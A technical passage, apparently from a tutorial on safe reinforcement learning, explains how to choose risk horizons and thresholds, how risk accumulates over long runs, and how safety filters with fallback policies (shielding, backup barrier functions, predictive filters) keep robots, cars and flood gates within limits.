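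The designer can trade N against h in this way only when harm is about equally likely at every step. In the braking car example, a stricter threshold could not make up for a window too short to include the harm. When harm is delayed, N has to cover the delay, and h then sets how much risk the agent may take.

### How risk adds up over a long run

An agent that keeps its N-step risk within h can use up the whole allowance in every window. Divide a long run into k windows of N steps. If the agent is still safe at the start of a window, its risk over that window is at most h, so it survives the window with probability at least 1 − h. It therefore survives all k windows with probability at least (1 − h)^k, which gives

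$$\text{risk over } kN \text{ steps}\;\le\;1-(1-h)^k$$

With a risk threshold of h = 0.01 and a run of 1,000 steps, the bound on the chance of an accident is 63 percent for a horizon of N = 10 and 9.6 percent for N = 100. The threshold means a 1 percent chance of an accident only if N covers the whole run.

The true risk may be much lower than the bound. The drone reaches the bound if it always flies in the worst permitted wind, but an agent that faces danger in only one window has a total risk of at most 1 percent. The bound applies only if the limit holds in every state the agent visits and the risk is calculated for the policy the agent actually follows. If the designer calculates risk for a flood gate that responds perfectly but the trained agent responds late, the bound does not apply.

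*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of the same form for a wheeled robot crossing a crowd. If the robot's collision risk is at most β in each of K control steps, it finishes without a collision with probability at least (1 − β)^K. In their simulation β was 0.5 and a step lasted 0.1 seconds, so over a seven-second trip the guaranteed probability is 0.5^70, or practically zero. The robot nevertheless reached its goal in 97 percent of 500 test runs and collided in 2.6 percent, rates that nobody could have predicted from β. The safety constraint did help, since the robot collided in 19.6 percent of runs without it. To guarantee a collision rate of at most 2.6 percent over 70 steps, β would have to be about 0.0004.

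Another approach does the long look-ahead before the system runs. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, point out that noise lets risk accumulate even when a system is very likely to stay safe over each short interval. They first estimate the probability of staying safe over a long window from each state. The controller may let this probability fall while it is well above the required level. Once the probability reaches that level, the controller must choose actions that keep it from falling on average. The controller needs to look only an instant ahead while running, but the preliminary estimates can take a lot of computation because rare accidents are hard to sample.

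A designer could also limit the risk over the whole future. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) requires at least a chosen probability that a system stays within its limits forever. Such problems are described there as notoriously difficult, partly because the best policy may have to act at random and depend on past events. The drone could never meet this requirement, because with any constant p above 0 it eventually crashes. For such a system, the designer has to state the acceptable risk for a definite period, such as a flight or a year. The whole-run constraint in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* sets such a limit directly when the run has a fixed length.

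### Where the constraint applies

If h = 0 and the limit holds in every state the policy reaches, N = 1 is enough for permanent safety, because each of those states is certain to be followed by a safe one.

This does not contradict the calculation that the braking car needs N = 41, because a policy can meet the one-step limit everywhere only if it never enters an irrecoverable state. At 20 metres per second and 39 metres from an obstacle, the car cannot avoid a crash. Its one-step risk is still 0 there, but it rises to 1 just before the impact, where the policy breaks the limit.

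Training algorithms seldom achieve this ideal. With N = 1, the risk estimate is high only just before the impact, when no action can help. The agent needed to brake about 40 steps earlier, and the algorithm has to learn this from the later violation. With N = 41, the estimate is already high for the action that makes the crash unavoidable. N also matters whenever h is above 0, because risk then accumulates from window to window.

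#### Checking only the next action

Some agents check each action before carrying it out. In *Recovery RL* (2020), a safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a violation if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows its current policy. If the estimate is above a threshold, a separate recovery policy chooses the action instead. With a one-step risk estimate, the recovery policy would take over only at the last step before a possible violation, so the estimate has to cover enough future steps for recovery to work.

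The paper reports that in most of its tasks the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The critic had predicted the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation. The warning may have come too late, or the recovery policy may have been poor. Rewinding a simulator to the moment of the warning and trying a better controller would distinguish these two explanations.

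#### How averaging hides harm

A policy that always causes harm can still meet a limit on average risk. Suppose the limit is 0.01 and a delivery robot falls down a staircase at the end of every 1,000-step run. With N = 1, the risk is 1 in the last state before the fall and 0 in the other 999, so the average is 0.001. With N = 10, the risk is 1 in the last ten states and the average is 0.01, which still meets the limit. The policy exceeds the limit only if N is 11 or more. If the same limit applied in every state, the policy would exceed it even with N = 1.

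When accidents are rare, the average N-step risk is roughly N times the accident rate per step, so a limit of h on that average allows about h/N accidents per step. For h = 0.01, that is one accident in 1,000 steps with N = 10 and one in 10,000 with N = 100.

Limits on expected cost have the same weakness. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can stay within a cost budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. It adds a limit on the cost of each action, which the controller calculates from the remaining budget and the number of steps left.

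*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) applies the limit separately to every starting state from which some policy could meet it, and leaves out the rest. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for comparing safe driving algorithms, includes a version of this method in which a neural network gives each state its own Lagrange multiplier. A dangerous state can then carry a heavy penalty even if the car rarely starts there.

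#### States that meet the limit only for now

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes states that are "initially feasible", where some policy meets the constraint now, from those that are "endlessly feasible", where such a policy will always exist. With N = 10 and h = 0, the car 30 metres from the obstacle is initially feasible because full braking keeps it safe for ten steps, but it is not endlessly feasible because no policy can prevent the crash. With N = 41, the two sets of states are the same. Raising N further excludes no more states if the car responds predictably and the calculation assumes the best possible braking.

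### Discounting compared with a fixed window

A designer can use a cost discount factor, γ̄, instead of a fixed window. With γ̄ = 0.96, harm 50 steps away keeps 13 percent of its weight, and harm 100 steps away keeps 1.7 percent.

| Steps until harm | Weight with N = 25 | Weight with γ̄ = 0.96 | Weight with γ̄ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 66% | 90% |
| 25 | 100% | 36% | 78% |
| 50 | 0% | 13% | 61% |
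| 100 | 0% | 1.7% | 37% |

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ̄), is the sum of all the discount weights. It is 25 steps for a discount factor of 0.96 and 100 steps for 0.99. A factor of 0.96 therefore gives the same total weight as an undiscounted window of 25 steps, but it puts 36 percent of that weight on steps after the 25th, so harm within the first 25 steps counts for less.

Discounting also makes the threshold harder to interpret. With γ̄ = 0.96, a discounted risk of 0.13 can mean a 13 percent chance of immediate harm or certain harm 50 steps away. If the threshold is 0.05, the agent may ignore a crash that is sure to happen 74 or more steps away, or a crash with a 10 percent probability only 17 steps away. How far ahead the agent has to avoid harm therefore depends on the threshold and on how likely the harm is.

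Lowering the discount factor also loosens a fixed limit on total discounted cost, which may be why the CPO agent in Safe-Push ignored risk. With γ̄ = 0.96, an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step accumulates a discounted cost of only 25, so a limit of 25 would permit any behavior.

Software that supports only discounted risk can still enforce a limit on N-step risk. Every violation within N steps keeps a weight of at least γ̄ to the power N, so

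$$V_N(s)\le\frac{V^{\bar{\gamma}}_{\infty}(s)}{\bar{\gamma}^{N}}$$

where the numerator is the discounted probability of a first violation over the whole future. If the designer multiplies h by γ̄ to the power N and applies the result to discounted risk, the N-step risk stays within h. For N = 50, the new threshold is 0.13h with a factor of 0.96 and 0.61h with 0.99. This makes the agent more cautious than a real window would, especially about immediate harm, which now has to meet the lower threshold with almost no discount.

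A fixed window suits a delay with a known maximum, such as the time a vehicle takes to stop. The flood gate needs N = 17 hourly steps. To give an overflow 17 hours away 90 percent of its full weight by discounting instead, the designer would need a discount factor of about 0.994, which has an effective horizon of 162 hours. The agent would give substantial weight to storms almost a week away, when forecasts are poor. With a 17-step window, the overflow counts in full and later storms do not count.

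Discounting suits harm that usually comes soon but has no clear maximum delay. It reduces the weight of later harm gradually, with no cutoff after step N, so an error of a few steps in the estimated delay matters less than it would with a fixed horizon. *Bresa* (2025), a method for robots that touch and push objects, gives its safety critic a separate discount factor because risk depends on shorter-term effects than the task does.

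A discount factor very close to 1 also makes states harder to tell apart. *Recovery RL* maps estimated risk in simulated navigation tasks. The high-risk areas around obstacles spread as the discount factor rose, and at the highest value they covered so much of the map that safe and unsafe states were hard to distinguish. With a discount factor of exactly 1, a perfect critic would give the probability that the policy ever violates the constraint, which may be close to 1 from every state.

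### Letting violations shorten the horizon

The random horizon in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* removes the need to choose N. At each step, the chance of continuing is γ multiplied by a second factor, α, which falls when the agent exceeds a limit:

$$\alpha=e^{-\lambda c}$$

Here c is the amount by which the agent exceeds its limits, and λ controls how severely violations count. With λ = 0.2 and c = 1, α is 0.82. If γ is 0.99, the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about five for as long as the violation continues. The agent loses part of the current step's reward and most of its expected later reward, so it has a reason to avoid violations.

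The researchers tested the method on three simulated human bodies, the largest with 90 muscles. The agent had to walk with little effort while keeping to limits on speed, joint forces and the force of each footstep. They measured the share of the walking cycle in which its movements were close to those of real people. On the largest body, their main algorithm scored 62.9 percent, against 64.6 percent for an existing method that adjusts the effort penalty during training. The main algorithm reached its best score after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the existing method. That comparison uses the best checkpoint from three runs per method, so the exact ratio is unreliable. But the main algorithm learned to walk stably within 5 to 10 million steps on all three bodies, while the existing method fluctuated more.

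These tests do not show how well the method handles delayed harm. A footstep that is too hard exceeds the limit almost immediately, so the agent does not have to connect the violation with an action many steps earlier. For an overflow 17 hours away, the designer would still have to account for the delay when choosing γ.

The method also does not limit total harm. After a serious violation, the modelled chance of survival is close to zero, and further violations hardly lower it. Two policies can therefore have the same survival probability and very different total costs. On eight standard tasks with a limit on total cost, the method generally reduced violations while keeping competitive rewards. On one of them, CarButton, a version with fixed λ either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward. On another, PointGoal, neither of the method's two algorithms met the limit of 25 after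 a million steps. One averaged a cost of 23.3 after three million steps, but with a spread of 11.4, so some runs probably exceeded the limit. A designer who needs to limit total exposure, for example to radiation, should constrain total cost.

### Learning the threshold as well as the risk

*Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the window with a learned estimate of all future violations. For each state, a neural network predicts the discounted total by which the current policy will exceed its limits, and how uncertain that total is. The method then calculates the average total over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10 percent, and requires it to stay below a threshold, δ. A controller that uses a model of the robot's movements converts each proposed action into one that respects this threshold.

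A threshold of zero would guarantee safety if the estimates were perfect, but in practice the network's predicted average is always slightly above zero, so no state would qualify. A very low threshold also stops the agent from exploring. In a simulated air hockey task, the agent learned both the game and the constraint more slowly with very low thresholds, because it had too little experience of where the dangers were. High thresholds led to more violations.

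The researchers therefore let δ change during training. After each episode, the algorithm compares the actual cost with a budget, then lowers δ if the cost was above the budget and raises it if the cost was below. The designer chooses the budget instead of the threshold.

They tested the method on three simulated tasks with 25 random seeds each. In one, a wheeled robot had to avoid another robot with a moving arm. There, the method clearly did better than the alternatives on both safety and reward, and it was the only one whose robot learned to actively avoid collisions. In air hockey it was safer but learned more slowly, and its final score was lower because it did not hit the puck hard near the edge of the table.

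The third task was to move a cart while keeping a pole upright, and the main experiment used a budget of 40. Budgets of 0.1 and 5 were too low: δ shrank towards zero and the agent only balanced the pole at its starting point. A competing method that raises the penalty for violations, without excluding any states, coped better with low budgets. Günster and colleagues note that strict enforcement may still be preferable where safety is critical.

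The designer also needs a reasonable model of the robot's movements, and the agent has to visit unsafe states to learn what they lead to, which makes training on a real robot difficult. The designer still has to choose a discount factor. If that factor gives delayed harm almost no weight, changing δ to match a discounted budget cannot correct the problem.

### A procedure for choosing h

A designer who uses a fixed window can calculate h from the long-run bound. The starting point is the acceptable risk, R, over a definite period of L steps, such as a 1 percent chance of an overflow in a year. The delay then gives N, including any safety margin. The period contains k = L/N windows, rounded up, and solving the bound for h gives

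$$h=1-(1-R)^{1/k}$$

When R is small, h is close to RN/L, so if the designer doubles N, h should roughly double. Raising N with h unchanged also lowers the permitted accident rate, which confounds many experiments that compare horizons.

For the flood gate, a year has 8,760 hourly steps, or 516 windows of 17 steps. An annual risk of 1 percent requires h to be about 0.00002. With h = 0.01, the bound on annual risk would be 99.4 percent.

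Such a low threshold may be unnecessary because the gate is not in danger all year. Suppose only severe storms can cause an overflow, at most ten storms occur a year, and each lasts no more than 12 hours. A 17-hour window that begins with a storm covers all the danger from it. The designer can then use k = 10, which gives a threshold of 0.001, about 50 times as high.

The designer also has to check that such a small risk can be measured. If a policy gets through 3,000 independent simulated storms without an overflow, the designer can be 95 percent confident that its average risk per storm is below 0.001. For a threshold of 0.00002, the same test would take about 150,000 windows. These tests measure an average, so the designer should run some of them from the most dangerous starting states.

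A learned critic's output may not be accurate enough to use as a probability. *SEVI* (2026), a system for training robots to handle objects, uses 50 successful and 50 failed runs per task to set the level of estimated risk at which a recovery policy takes over. The levels were 0.44 for plucking a block, 0.61 for moving a nut and 0.65 for inserting a USB plug. These levels are triggers for recovery, so putting them into the long-run bound would give a meaningless result. With such a trigger, the designer has to measure how often the complete system, including its recovery policy, fails and compare that rate directly with R.

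## When a safe fallback makes a longer horizon bolder

Whether a longer horizon makes an agent more cautious depends on what the safety rule requires. If the agent must be able to avoid harm for the next T seconds, the rule gets stricter as T grows, because there is more time for something to go wrong. If it must be able to reach a safe state within T seconds, the rule gets easier to meet, because the agent has longer to get there.

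Take a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, with an obstacle 40 metres ahead. Under an avoidance rule, the car may travel at speed v if full braking would prevent a collision for the next T seconds. A braking car covers vT − 2.5T² metres in that time, so for T up to 4 seconds the rule permits

$$v\le\frac{40}{T}+2.5\,T$$

Under a stopping rule, the car may travel at speed v if full braking would stop it within T seconds and before it reaches the obstacle. Full braking slows the car by 5 metres per second every second, so its speed limit is 5T metres per second. The limit stops rising at 20 metres per second because the car needs all 40 metres to stop from that speed.

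| T | Top speed, avoidance rule | Impact speed from there under full braking | Top speed, stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 42.5 m/s | 37.5 m/s | 5 m/s |
| 2 s | 25 m/s | 15 m/s | 10 m/s |
| 3 s | 20.8 m/s | 5.8 m/s | 15 m/s |
| 4 s | 20 m/s | 0 m/s | 20 m/s |

The two speed limits meet at 20 metres per second when the horizon reaches 4 seconds, and longer horizons change neither. A horizon that is too short makes the car dangerous under the avoidance rule and slow under the stopping rule. At T = 1, the stopping rule limits the car to a speed from which it could stop in 2.5 metres, although it has 40 metres available. A designer who is unsure of the right horizon therefore has a strong reason to prefer the stopping rule, because a mistake would delay the car instead of causing a crash.

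The stopping rule adds the terminal condition that the predicted run must end in a safe terminal set, where a controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Here that set contains the states at rest short of the obstacle, and the fallback policy is full braking. The reversal, in which a longer horizon makes the controller bolder, holds for any system with such a set. If the fallback brings the system into the set within T seconds and keeps it there, the system is still in the set after T + 1 seconds, so every state that passes the test at T also passes it at T + 1.

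The same happens when outcomes are random. In the wet-road example, a car that is Close to another vehicle has a 0.20 probability of crashing within two steps, but a 0.70 probability of not having stopped safely by then. As the window grows, the probability of a crash rises and the probability of not having stopped safely falls. Both approach 0.40, the probability that the car ever crashes.

### Plans that are safe to the last step

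With T = 2, the avoidance rule permits 24 metres per second. Two seconds of full braking take the car 38 metres, so the plan ends with the car 2 metres short of the obstacle and still moving at 14 metres per second. The plan contains no collisions, but the car would hit the obstacle in the next step.

Suppose the car follows this plan for 0.2 seconds and then plans again. It is now 35.3 metres from the obstacle and moving at 23 metres per second, and it would travel 36 metres in two more seconds of full braking. No safe plan remains, even though the car has braked as hard as it can from the start. Control engineers call this a loss of feasibility.

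A terminal condition, such as requiring a car's plan to end with the car at rest, prevents the controller from running out of safe plans. After one step, the car can follow the rest of its plan and then stay at rest for one more step, which gives a new plan of full length. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) uses this argument to prove that its controller always has a safe plan, provided that the controller has one at the start and that errors in its model stay within a known bound.

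### How a filter uses the fallback

A safety filter is a program that checks each action a trained agent proposes and changes it if necessary. The agent can then use any policy, including one trained without regard to safety. Three common designs use a fallback in different ways.

The predictive safety filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) searches at every step for a sequence of N actions that keeps the system within its limits and ends in the safe terminal set. The first action must be as close as possible to the one the agent proposed. The filter applies this first action, which is the proposed action itself whenever a safe sequence can begin with it. If a later search fails, the filter searches again with a shorter horizon that ends when the last successful plan would have ended. The rest of that plan still leads to the terminal set,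 where a known controller takes over.

Model predictive shielding simulates the agent's policy for one step and then the fallback policy for a fixed time, without any search. If the simulated run stays safe and ends in the terminal set, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback acts. The system therefore visits only states from which the fallback works.

A backup control barrier function limits how quickly the system may use up its safety margin. The filter simulates the fallback from the present state and records m, the smallest margin along the run, including how far inside the terminal set it ends. It then chooses the action closest to the agent's that satisfies

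$$\frac{dm}{dt}\ge-\alpha(m)$$

where α is an increasing function that is 0 when m is 0. With α(m) = 2m, a margin of 3 metres may shrink at up to 6 metres per second, and a margin of 0.1 metres at only 0.2. The fallback policy defines the margin but may never control the machine.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a review of these methods, explains that the length of the simulated fallback determines how far the permitted region extends beyond the terminal set. A simulation of length zero confines the system to the terminal set, and a longer one enlarges the region.

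#### A second horizon before the fallback

Shielding can intervene unnecessarily. Suppose a car's fallback is to move to an empty lane two lanes over, but another vehicle is passing in the lane between. Moving over now would cause a crash, so the check fails, even though the car could safely continue in its own clear lane and move over later.

A method called gatekeeper looks for the latest time at which the agent can safely switch to the fallback. It tests many switching times, up to a chosen number of seconds ahead, by simulating the agent's policy until the switch and the fallback afterward. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the agent's action in every state where shielding does, since shielding is the special case with one switching time.

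The methods were compared in a simulated hallway. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. Stopping in the hallway was therefore unsafe, and the terminal set consisted of the goal and a pocket in the side wall. Every method simulated its fallback for 12 seconds, and gatekeeper could first follow the agent's policy for up to 10 seconds.

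| Method | Steps on which the agent's action went ahead | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes |

The robots using the barrier function and shielding kept retreating to the pocket, while the robot using gatekeeper let the obstacle pass once and then went to the goal. The figures are averages over only five trials, but the difference in behaviour is clear.

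The extra boldness depends on good predictions. If the robot can switch safely only late in the plan, it has no working fallback until then. If the obstacle arrives earlier than predicted, the robot may be too far from both the pocket and the goal to reach either in time. A designer should therefore limit the time before the switch to the period over which predictions of other moving objects are reliable.

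### When the terminal set is unknown

Some machines have no known safe terminal set. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) replaces the set with a long simulation. Its filter runs a fixed policy for T seconds and records the worst violation, or the smallest margin if there is no violation. Because the filter ignores everything after T, it works like the avoidance rule, and too short a horizon makes it unsafe.

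They tested this on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. It had to keep its handlebar within 54 degrees of upright and stay within 2 metres of its starting line, while the policy under the filter always commanded maximum acceleration. With a 5-second horizon, the filter overestimated the region from which it could keep the Segway safe, and an example run that started inside that region broke the limits. With 10 seconds, the estimate was much more accurate, and a 30-second horizon did not visibly shrink it further.

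The researchers compared these regions on a plot and did not report their sizes. They also used an exact model in this test. Even so, the result suggests a practical check, which is to lengthen the horizon until the predicted safe region stops shrinking.

Knoedler and colleagues also prove that T is long enough when the worst moment under the simulated policy comes before T for every starting state that the filter accepts. For the braking car, that moment is when it comes to rest. The filter can use any policy, but a poor one makes it more restrictive than necessary.

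Another approach changes the planner's cost function. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, study a planner that steers a system towards a target. Without a terminal condition, a plan need not end near the target, so the planner may later run out of permitted actions. They add M further steps to an N-step plan and multiply their cost by a weight, λ.

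Their proof assumes that planning M steps ahead already works within some region around the target. Let d be the lowest possible cost of a step outside that region, and β the M-step cost at its edge. They show that if λ is large enough, an optimal plan that is outside the region at step N has never entered it. Such a plan costs at least d on each of its first N steps and more than λβ on the rest. Any optimal plan that satisfies

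$$\text{cost}\le Nd+\lambda\beta$$

must therefore be inside the region at step N, although no constraint requires it.

Raising λ enlarges the set of starting states with this guarantee without changing the horizon. In a small example with N = 10 and M = 6, the set grew as λ rose from 1.3 to 10,000. However, the upper bound on the cost of the whole trajectory also grows in proportion to λ. The theory assumes an exact model and gives no guarantee for states from which the system cannot reach the region within N steps.

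### What a longer horizon gains in practice

*Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, 2026) shows the reversal with a simulated drone. The drone started at a height of 11 metres and had to descend into a slot one metre wide to reach a goal at height 0. Its fallback was to climb back to a hover at 12 metres. The further it descended, the longer the climb would take, so the horizon limited how low it could go. With a standard backup barrier function, the drone stopped at 8.64 metres with a 5-second horizon and at 5.04 metres with a 7.5-second horizon, and it reached the goal with a 10-second horizon.

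Uzun and Daş then reached the goal with a 5-second horizon by having the filter store small regions along simulated fallback runs. The filter stores a region after checking that the fallback leads from it to another stored region or to the hover. A new prediction then only has to reach a stored region, because the filter has already checked that the rest of the climb is safe. The total climb can therefore take longer than 5 seconds, although no single prediction does.

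The memory allows the horizon to be halved, but computing time falls by less than half. Simulating the fallback typically took 1.2 milliseconds for a 5-second horizon and 2.5 milliseconds for a 10-second one, but checking more than 6,000 stored regions added as much as 0.5 milliseconds per step. The drone also had to wait for the filter to add regions to the memory, which happened after 5, 10 and 15 seconds. Each addition let the drone descend further.

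A learned terminal set can also make a short horizon sufficient. In the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trained neural networks to estimate which states still allow a robot to avoid a collision, then used the estimate as a planner's terminal condition. In simulations and on real robots, these methods avoided collisions better than rules based only on distance or designed by hand, especially when the planning horizon was short. Some of the networks can only subtract from the measured distance to an obstacle, so an error can't make the obstacle itself look safe, but it could still make a state look safe when the robot is too close and moving too fast to stop.

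#### Planning a better recovery

A fallback such as full braking can keep an agent safe but leave it stuck. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) keeps the usual check but changes what happens when an action fails it. A planner looks n steps ahead for the recovery with the most reward, and may only plan to visit states from which the ordinary fallback still works. If the planner finds no such recovery, the agent uses the ordinary fallback.

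The researchers compared planning horizons of n = 1, 5 and 9 steps in a task where the agent had to pass through openings in two thick rotating walls. Planning one step ahead did not work. With n = 5, the agent earned far more reward and triggered the shield much less often. With n = 9, it learned faster but ended at the same level as with n = 5.

The check on the fallback guarantees safety at every n, so n is not a risk horizon and affects only how well the agent recovers. The planner also adds a learned estimate of reward beyond its last step, which helps explain why five steps were enough. In the same task, ordinary shielding intervened about 240 times per episode and the agent's average return was slightly negative. With the planner and n = 5, the shield intervened 24 times and the average return was 13.

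#### Gentler corrections

Safety filters can also make a machine jerk back and forth. The agent heads for a limit, the filter pushes it back, and the agent heads for the limit again. A standard predictive filter makes this more likely because it changes the agent's next action as little as possible, even if that makes a large correction necessary a moment later.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made their filter minimise corrections over the next M steps. They tested it on a small drone whose controller tried to fly 1.5 metres to each side, past the limit of 0.75 metres. Raising M from 1 to 10 reduced the oscillation near the limit from 16.3 centimetres to 3.6. The filter intervened on more steps, 194 of 497 compared with 76, but its largest correction was about a third smaller.

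Every version used a planning horizon of 10 steps, so these results show the effect of spreading corrections over time, not of looking further ahead for danger. A filter that is safe but jerky may need a larger M without a change to its safety horizon.

### What the longer horizon costs

How much computing time a longer horizon adds depends on the method. Simulating one fixed fallback for twice as long takes about twice the time, as in the example of the drone in the slot. Searching for the best sequence of actions takes more computation. Knoedler and colleagues note that the search time typically grows with the cube of the horizon, so doubling the horizon would make the search take about eight times as long.

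The computation needed for tree search grows even faster with the horizon. With ten possible actions per step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and a billion of nine. Banerjee and colleagues examine only a small sample of these sequences, but their planner still took 0.4 seconds per step when the shield intervened. The code was unoptimised, but at that speed it could not control a robot that must make ten decisions a second.

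A longer horizon also cannot make up for a weak fallback. If the fallback slows the car at only 2.5 metres per second squared, the car can stop within 40 metres only from speeds up to 14.1 metres per second, however large T is. The stopping rule then limits the car to that speed, even though its brakes could stop it in the same distance from 20 metres per second. A designer who finds that extending the horizon no longer helps should try to improve the fallback.

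Overestimating the braking is worse than underestimating it. If the filter assumes braking at 5 metres per second squared and the road is wet, the vehicle may be unable to stop as predicted, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also fails if the place where the system stops can become dangerous later, as with the press in the robot arm example.

Growing uncertainty can undo the benefit of a longer horizon. In the filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger, the range of possible states widens with every predicted step, and the filter tightens its limits to match. Suppose the car's filter adds one metre of clearance for each second of its horizon. The permitted speed is then the smaller of 5T and the speed from which the car can stop within 40 − T metres. It peaks at about 19 metres per second when T is 3.8 seconds and falls to 17.3 when T is 10. With a better error model that stopped adding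 clearance once the car was at rest, the longer horizon would not lower the permitted speed.

Ignoring the uncertainty can lead to collisions. Knoedler and colleagues flew a small quadcopter past an obstacle with a horizon of 5 seconds. It collided on all six planned paths with a filter that assumed an exact model, and on none with a filter that took the worst of 64 simulated disturbances. The first filter could also avoid collisions, but only after careful tuning of how quickly it let the margin shrink.

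### When no fallback exists

A flood gate may have no action equivalent to stopping. Closing the gate can't bring back water already on its way to the town, and during a storm it makes the reservoir fill faster. Opening it fully may flood the town. None of these filters can guarantee safety if every available policy leads to harm.

Keeping more of the reservoir empty at all times can create a safe terminal set if there is always room for the largest storm the reservoir must survive and the water already in the river is within the town's limit.

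Another option is to limit the action that cannot be undone. In the town example, a gate that never releases more than 800 m³/s always leaves room in the river for the side stream, so water already on its way cannot flood the town. But the reservoir then empties more slowly, so the agent must start emptying it 9.4 hours before the storm instead of 7.0. If an overflow counts as the unsafe event, N rises from 20 hourly steps to 22.

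If neither option is acceptable, the designer has to use the avoidance rule and make N long enough to cover the whole delay. The prediction should continue until the storm has ended and the last of the released water has passed the town.

If forecasts don't reach far enough ahead, the remaining choice is to build a fallback, such as an emergency channel or a basin for water the reservoir cannot hold. The horizon then needs to cover only the time it takes to bring the reservoir under control with the fallback, provided it can handle the rest of the storm.

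## Finding out by experiment when a horizon is too long

Where an agent has no safe fallback, the delay before harm sets a lower limit on N but not an upper one. With exact predictions and no allowed risk, N would need no upper limit, because a window longer than H* + 1 steps rules out nothing more. Real agents rely on learned estimates that usually get less accurate the further ahead they predict, so at some window length an agent starts avoiding situations that would not have harmed it. The designer can find that length with a sweep, an experiment that trains or runs the same agent with several values of N.

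### How a long horizon makes an agent too cautious

Small prediction errors add up, and a careful agent has to allow for their total. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) describes SPICE, a system that learns a model of how the environment changes in one step. SPICE uses this model to work out which action sequences stay safe over the whole horizon, even with the worst possible error at each step. If the agent proposes an action that begins no such sequence, SPICE substitutes the closest action that does.

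They illustrate this with a car travelling at a speed of 0.9 under a speed limit of 1. An acceleration of a adds 0.1a to its speed at each step, and noise can add up to 0.01 more. With a horizon of one step, the car may accelerate by up to 0.9. With two steps, the maximum acceleration falls to 0.8 if the car cannot brake later. If we extend the example, each further step lowers the maximum by another 0.1, so at ten steps the car may not accelerate at all, and at eleven no permitted action remains. Yet the noise would have to take its worst value ten times in a row to add 0.1. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01 at each step, its total after ten steps has a standard deviation of only 0.018.

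Checking the model one step at a time does not reveal whether a horizon is too long. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned model on a navigation task, and the version with the smallest one-step error was the worst for long-range planning. The versions also differed in how much history they used, so accuracy may not explain the difference in planning. A designer should still measure prediction error at the horizon the agent will use. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids long simulations by adding a safety critic's estimate at the end of a shorter one.

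An agent in training also makes mistakes that it will later unlearn, and these raise its estimated risk. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that one-step risk does not depend on the policy, because the window ends before the policy chooses again. Suppose a robot walks beside a ledge. To explore, it takes a random action on 10 percent of steps, and a quarter of those actions take it over the edge. If its first step along the path is safe, the estimated risk of taking that step is 0 with N = 1, 20 percent with N = 10 and 71 percent with N = 50. A threshold of 5 percent would rule out the path at any horizon longer than three steps, although the finished policy might walk it safely.

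*Recursive Constraints* deals with this by building the policy one horizon at a time. It finds a policy for one step, uses that policy to calculate two-step risk, and continues up to N. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* instead assumes that every later action will be the safest the agent knows. Both methods leave exploration out of the risk estimate, which is reasonable in a simulator. But if the robot is learning beside a real ledge, its random actions are dangerous and the estimate should include them.

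Harm that comes long after an action also makes poor training data. Suppose a walking robot has a 1 percent chance per step of falling from a random push, and that scuffing a foot adds a 30 percent chance of a fall within ten steps. With N = 10, the robot falls within the window in 37 percent of cases after a scuff and 10 percent otherwise. With N = 50, the figures are 58 and 39 percent. The scuff is just as dangerous, but the critic now has to detect its effect among many more falls that it didn't cause.

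Ju and colleagues reduce this noise by multiplying a failure's weight in training by 0.95 for each step of delay. A failure 25 steps away keeps 28 percent of its weight, and one 50 steps away keeps 8 percent. Failures at the far end of a 50-step window therefore have little effect on the critic's training.

Longer windows also assign blame for harm to more actions. When a robot falls at the end of a 50-step window, all 50 actions look worse, though perhaps only one caused the fall. The harmless actions also occur in runs without a fall, so more data can correct their estimates, but until then the agent may avoid them.

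A planner can also lose reward because long safe plans are hard to find. If a random action keeps a robot within its limits 80 percent of the time, 11 percent of random ten-step plans are safe, but only 0.1 percent of 30-step plans are. Practical planners improve their samples as they go, but the difficulty remains. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) compared two such planners with one that also adjusts a sampled plan step by step to meet the safety constraint. With the same computing time, the adjusted plans earned significantly more reward at horizons of 20 and 30 steps. A drop in return at a long horizon may therefore come from the search, even if the risk estimates are sound.

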